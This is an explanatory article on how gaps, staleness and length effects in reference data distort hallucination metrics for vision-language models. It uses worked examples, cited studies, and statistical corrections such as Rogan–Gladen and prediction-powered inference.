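Ovcharov's experiment kept the text fixed and changed the reference, whereas papers on reducing hallucination change the text and keep the reference fixed. Gaps in a fixed reference can still make the reported reduction too small, too large or wrong in direction. The formula below shows when each error occurs. Its derivation and the worked cases, which use invented numbers, are original, but epidemiologists have long used an equation of the same form.

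### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a metric flags every mention that its reference cannot confirm. Three quantities determine the rate it measures:

- **h** is the true hallucination rate.
- **m** is the gap rate, the share of correct mentions that the reference lacks.
- **f** is the share of hallucinated mentions that the reference confirms by mistake, such as an invented name that happens to match an entry.

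Out of 100 mentions, 100h are hallucinated, and the metric flags a share 1 − f of them. The other 100(1 − h) are correct, and the metric flags a share m of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 100 gives the measured rate r:

> r = h(1 − f) + (1 − h)m

In 100 mentions with h at 20 percent, m at 25 percent and f at zero, the metric flags all 20 hallucinated mentions and 20 of the 80 correct ones, so the measured rate is 40 percent and half the flags are wrong.

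If a changed system has the same m and f as the baseline, the relative reduction is too small by a predictable factor:

> reported reduction = true reduction × (1 − m ÷ baseline r)

### Four worked cases

Each case starts with 100 mentions, of which 20 are hallucinated, and with f at zero.

Gaps in the reference can make a reduction in hallucination look smaller than it is. If a better model makes 10 hallucinated mentions out of 100 instead of 20, and the gap rate stays at 25 percent, the metric wrongly flags an average of 22.5 of its 90 correct mentions. The measured rate falls from 40 to 32.5 percent, which is a reduction of 18.75 percent, while the true reduction is 50 percent. Even a model that never hallucinated would have a measured rate of 25 percent, so the reported reduction could not exceed 37.5 percent.

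Substitution can lower the measured rate without fixing any errors. Suppose a rewriting program only changes correct names to the spellings in the reference, such as "Bruxelles" to "Brussels", and the gap rate drops from 25 to 5 percent. Out of 100 mentions, the metric still flags the same 20 hallucinations, but it now flags 4 correct mentions instead of 20, so the measured rate falls from 40 to 24 percent. The reported reduction is 40 percent, while the true reduction is zero. This is a particular risk when one graph supplies both the corrections and the score, as it may have in Hossain's study. Ovcharov's larger snapshot also lowered the measured rate without any change to the answers.

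**Staleness.** Ten of the correct mentions use new names that an old reference lacks, such as a stadium's new sponsored name. The metric flags these along with the 20 errors, for a total of 30 flags. A corrector then replaces the ten new names with the old ones and leaves the 20 errors alone. Flags fall from 30 to 20, while true errors rise from 20 to 30. In the formula, f rises from zero to a third because 10 of the 30 errors now match the reference.

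**Omission.** If a model writes half as much, with 50 mentions, its hallucinations halve to 10, but the true rate is still 20 percent. With m at 25 percent, flags also halve, from 40 to 20, and the measured rate stays at 40 percent.

| Case | Measured rate | Reported reduction | True rate | True change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | 40% → 32.5% | 18.75% | 20% → 10% | 50% lower |
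| Substitution | 40% → 24% | 40% | 20% → 20% | none |
| Staleness | 30% → 20% | 33% | 20% → 30% | 50% higher |
| Omission | 40% → 40% | 50% by count, 0% by rate | 20% → 20% | none |

### Dilution and substitution in one experiment

Real systems can show several of these effects at once. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) trained small vision-language models on detailed captions and, separately, on simplified ones. A language model had simplified the captions by removing details that the model being trained could not reliably recognise.

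They evaluated the resulting descriptions in two ways. Gemini split each description into single claims and compared them with a human-written description of the image. For 20 images per model, three people also checked each claim against the image itself. The arrows run from training on the original captions to training on the simplified ones:

| Model and captions | Claims the written reference did not confirm | Claims people found wrong |
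|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, human-written captions | 60.6% → 43.1% (29% lower) | 33.4% → 17.1% (49% lower) |
| PaliGemma, machine-written captions | 52.1% → 44.8% (14% lower) | 19.0% → 18.4% (3% lower) |

For LLaVA-7B, the written reference made the improvement look too small. For PaliGemma, it showed a reduction that the human check barely supports.

If f is zero, the formula gives a rough gap rate for each system. The gap rate fell from about 41 to 31 percent for LLaVA-7B and from about 41 to 32 percent for PaliGemma, probably because models trained on simpler captions mention fewer of the small details that written descriptions leave out. This drop alone could account for nearly all of PaliGemma's measured reduction. LLaVA-7B's true error rate also halved, but the remaining wrong flags made that improvement look smaller.

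The human figures are based on about 175 claims per model. For PaliGemma, the standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a real improvement of several points is possible.

### Shorter descriptions

A paper should also report caption recall, because neither the count of hallucinations nor the rate per mention reveals the loss of correct mentions in the omission case. If the images contain 160 identifiable things and each correct mention names a different one, a drop from 80 to 40 correct mentions lowers recall from 50 to 25 percent.

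The per-description rate is especially easy to lower by writing less. Suppose every mention has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then

> 12 mentions: 1 − 0.95^12 = 46%
>
> 6 mentions: 1 − 0.95^6 = 26%

Halving the number of mentions therefore cuts this rate by 42 percent, although each mention is as likely to be wrong as before.

*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a result much like this for VTI, an existing method. VTI shortened descriptions from 96.1 to 78.3 words and reduced the share containing a hallucinated object from 53 to 36 percent, but the per-mention rate did not improve. The paper's own method shortened descriptions less, to 87.6 words, and lowered the per-description rate further, to 29 percent. It also lowered the per-mention rate from 15.3 to 13.6 percent,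 a relative reduction of 11 percent, compared with 45 percent for the per-description rate.

Shortening descriptions can also lower the per-mention rate without making the remaining sentences more accurate. Errors are more common near the end of a description, as *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) also found, so cutting off the end removes a larger share of the errors than of the mentions.

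In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) show how much the length limit matters. They adjusted a small set of the model's internal components that seemed linked to hallucination. On 400 images, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 37 to 23 percent. But the changed model also wrote about half as much, averaging 29.6 words per description where the original averaged 61.1, and it named 70 percent of the objects present instead of 78 percent. The adjustment included training on pairs in which the preferred answer was a short human caption, which probably taught the model to write less.

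They then repeated the comparison with three limits on output length:

| Token limit | Baseline: words, faulty descriptions | Changed system: words, faulty descriptions | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 words, 28.0% | 27.9 words, 21.5% | 23% |
| 80 | 60.8 words, 36.5% | 29.6 words, 23.0% | 37% |
| 128 | 84.2 words, 51.3% | 43.7 words, 21.5% | 58% |

Sandhu and colleagues argue that the reduction is not just an effect of cutting text off, since it persists at every token limit. But at each limit, the changed system wrote only about half as many words as the baseline. Their lengths are closer when the changed system is limited to 128 tokens (43.7 words) and the baseline to 64 (49.5 words). Between those two, the per-description rate falls by 23 percent and the per-mention rate by 14 percent, from 10.7 to 9.2 percent. The baseline's 95 percent confidence interval for the per-mention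 rate runs from 8.6 to 12.7 percent, so chance could explain the per-mention difference. Sandhu and colleagues call a length-matched evaluation with human ratings the most important missing control.

*Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cuts the descriptions from both systems to their first 64 tokens before scoring them. Its method still had a lower per-description rate on all four models, and F1, which includes recall, was no lower than the baseline's. This is more convincing than a lower rate alone, but it does not cover errors after the 64th token. Lee's test, which stops the original model early enough for its recall to match that of the changed model, deals with the loss of content more directly.

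Hallucinations can also fall per caption but rise per character when captions get shorter. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, models trained on more concise data wrote captions that were 59 percent shorter, with 19 percent fewer hallucinated mentions per caption. That leaves 81 percent of the hallucinations in 41 percent of the text, or about twice as many per character, although the paper describes accuracy per character as similar and attributes the drop to brevity. The shorter captions may have contained more claims per sentence, which is why a rate per claim is more informative than one per character.

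### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If m and f are known, solving the formula for h recovers the true rate:

> h = (r − m) ÷ (1 − f − m)

In the dilution case, this turns the measured 32.5 percent back into (0.325 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 10 percent.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how many people have a disease when the test for it makes mistakes. Here, a flag corresponds to a positive test and a hallucination to the disease. The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, is 1 − f, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears, is 1 − m.

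The correction is unreliable when m and f are poorly estimated. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the test missed 13 of 221 infected people and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected estimate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

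Much of that uncertainty comes from the group of 32. If the test had wrongly flagged none of them, the corrected rate would have been 5.7 percent. If it had wrongly flagged two, the corrected rate would have been about −1 percent, which is impossible. The same problem arises with hallucination metrics when the measured rate is close to the gap rate, because a small error in m is then large compared with r − m.

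A relative reduction is even more sensitive. If both systems share the same m and f, the corrected reduction is

> (baseline r − new r) ÷ (baseline r − m)

The value of f cancels out, but the reduction still depends on m. In the dilution case, the correct m of 25 percent gives a reduction of 50 percent. Assuming an m of 20 percent instead gives 37.5 percent, and assuming 30 percent gives 75 percent.

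The correction can increase the distortion when m differs between the systems. In the substitution case, a researcher might measure m on the baseline and use the same 25 percent for the rewritten text. The corrected baseline rate is 20 percent, which is right, but the corrected rate for the rewritten text is (0.24 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about −1 percent. The uncorrected figures showed a false reduction of 40 percent, and the corrected ones suggest that the program eliminated hallucination.

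*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, judged their responses. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind (confidence interval 19 to 49).

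The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures judge quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or 1 − f − m in the notation above. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting for each model separately removed the false reversal, but the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which is too wide to be useful.

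The judges in HalDec-Bench also separated correct from incorrect sentences much better for some captioning models than for others. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* scored descriptions from 14 models by word matching, the share of their content words that appeared in human captions, and by a claim check, in which a language model checked each claim against those captions. The two rankings were essentially unrelated. Qwen3.5-4B came last by word matching and first by the claim check, because its long captions included words like "identify" and "analysis" that don't describe the picture. A program that only removed such words would appear to reduce hallucination under word matching.

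### An audit with 400 hand checks

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of mentions from both systems against the images. The sample must include mentions that the metric passed, because checking only the flagged ones would miss every false match.

Suppose a baseline and a changed system each produce 2,000 mentions. The metric flags 40 percent of the baseline's mentions and 24 percent of the changed system's, so the reported relative reduction is 40 percent. For each system, annotators check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged mentions without knowing which system produced them or whether the metric had flagged them.

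| | Baseline | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the metric | 40% | 24% |
| Hallucinated, of 100 flagged mentions | 50 | 75 |
| Hallucinated, of 100 unflagged mentions | 2 | 4 |

Each system's true rate is the average of its two groups, weighted by their size:

> baseline: 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 2% = 21.2%
>
> changed system: 0.24 × 75% + 0.76 × 4% = 21.0%

The reported reduction has almost disappeared. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 5.4. The audit rules out a true reduction of 40 percent, which would be a fall of about 8.5 points, but not a fall of 3 or 4 points. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because mentions in the same description tend to be right or wrong together.

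Dividing the checks equally between flagged and unflagged mentions is simple but not the most efficient. For the changed system, two-thirds of the variance comes from the unflagged group, which is three times as large as the flagged one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a small pilot with about ten labels of each type, and then more labels where they would reduce the uncertainty most. Its scheme divides the labels by the true verdict instead of the metric's, but a pilot would help here too.

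### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few hand labels with many automatic ones. It takes the automatic rate for all mentions and subtracts the average overcount in a random sample that people have checked. Suppose annotators check 200 random mentions from the baseline. The metric flagged 39 percent of them, and the annotators find 20.5 percent hallucinated. The metric's rate for all 2,000 mentions is 40 percent, so the estimate is

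> 40% − (39% − 20.5%) = 21.5%

A refined version, introduced in *PPI++* (2023), gives the metric a weight, λ, that depends on how informative its flags are:

> hand-labelled rate + λ × (automatic rate for all mentions − automatic rate in the sample)

With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 20.5% + 0.5 × (40% − 39%), or 21%. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives an estimate that uses only the hand labels.

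Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each estimator for yes-or-no labels and prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen. For the audit's baseline, with 200 random checks and the overall flag rate treated as exact, their formulas give:

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.1 points |
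| PPI | 3.0 points |
| Hand labels alone | 2.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.4 points |

Because so many flags are wrong, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the metric, and ordinary PPI is no more precise. PPI++ is worth using, but it reduces the number of hand checks needed by only about a third.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ intervals are guaranteed to improve on those from hand labels alone only for large samples, although the *PPI++* paper says they always do. With few labels, the method must estimate λ from very little data, which can add more error than the automatic labels remove. For normally distributed data with n hand labels, the method helps only if the correlation between automatic and hand labels is at least 1 ÷ √(n − 2). That is 0.35 for 10 labels and 0.07 for 200. Flags are yes-or-no data, so these values are only a rough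 guide, but the audit's correlation of about 0.58 is well above both.

Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the share of errors differs between the checked sample and the test data, provided that f and m are the same in both. PPI can be biased then. That condition may fail when one system is a rewritten version of the other, because rewriting can change m. Labelling a random sample of each system's own output avoids the assumption, but it doubles the labelling work, and every new system needs new labels.

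The number of labels needed is easy to underestimate. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points. But the raw score in that example is 30 percent and the judge wrongly accepts 30 percent of bad answers, so the corrected score is zero. The method cuts off the part of the interval below zero, which makes the interval unusually short. With the same judge and a raw score of 50 percent, their variance formula requires nearly 900 labels.

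*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many hand labels a study will need. It warns that researchers who treat automatic labels as hand labels will choose samples that are too small.

### Bounds when m is unknown

If hand labels are unavailable, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the Rogan–Gladen correction over a range of plausible values for m and f and discarding combinations that could not have produced the observed rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's error rates in the statistical model and allows them to differ between kinds of output. Both approaches need some basis for the assumed range.

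Another option is to count undetermined mentions first as correct and then as hallucinated, which gives lower and upper bounds on the hallucination rate. In the Atomium description, the scooter may or may not be in the image, so the rate is between 40 and 60 percent. Bounds on a reduction can be much wider. Suppose the reference contradicts 10 of the baseline's 100 mentions and lacks another 30, while it contradicts 8 of the changed system's 100 mentions and lacks another 16. The true rate is then between 10 and 40 percent for the baseline and between 8 and 24 percent for the changed system. If the two rates can vary independently within these ranges, the change could be anything from an 80 percent reduction to a 140 percent increase.

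Matching the mentions narrows the range. If the 16 undetermined mentions in the new text also appear in the old one, each is either right in both or wrong in both. The smallest possible reduction occurs when all 16 are wrong and the other 14 undetermined mentions in the baseline are right:

> (26 − 24) ÷ 26 = 8%

The largest occurs when the 16 are right and the 14 are wrong:

> (24 − 8) ÷ 24 = 67%

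The range is still wide, but it now shows that the changed system hallucinates less. Checking the 14 removed mentions by hand would narrow it further.

Such bounds assume that the other verdicts are correct. In the experiment by Yanuka and colleagues, the written reference contradicted 47.2 percent of the claims by LLaVA-7B trained on the original human captions, and left another 13.4 percent undetermined. That puts the error rate between 47.2 and 60.6 percent, yet people who looked at the images found only 33.4 percent of the claims wrong. They checked a much smaller sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the contradiction verdicts were wrong.

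### Separate references and dated copies

Scoring a corrector against a reference it has never used removes the advantage it would gain by copying the reference's wording. For example, a landmark system could draw its corrections from one knowledge graph while annotators score the results against signs, maps and official registers. This requires a second reference, often for places with poor records. The two sources may also share errors if both took entries from the same encyclopedia.

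Saving a dated copy of the reference requires little beyond storage, though a licence may forbid publishing it. Both systems can then be scored against the same entries, and other researchers can repeat the comparison. This prevents an update from changing m between the two measurements, but does not fix the staleness case, in which both measurements use the same old copy. A second comparison against an updated reference would expose that problem. With the ten new names added and the old ones marked as out of date, the metric would flag 20 mentions before the rewrite and 30 after it.
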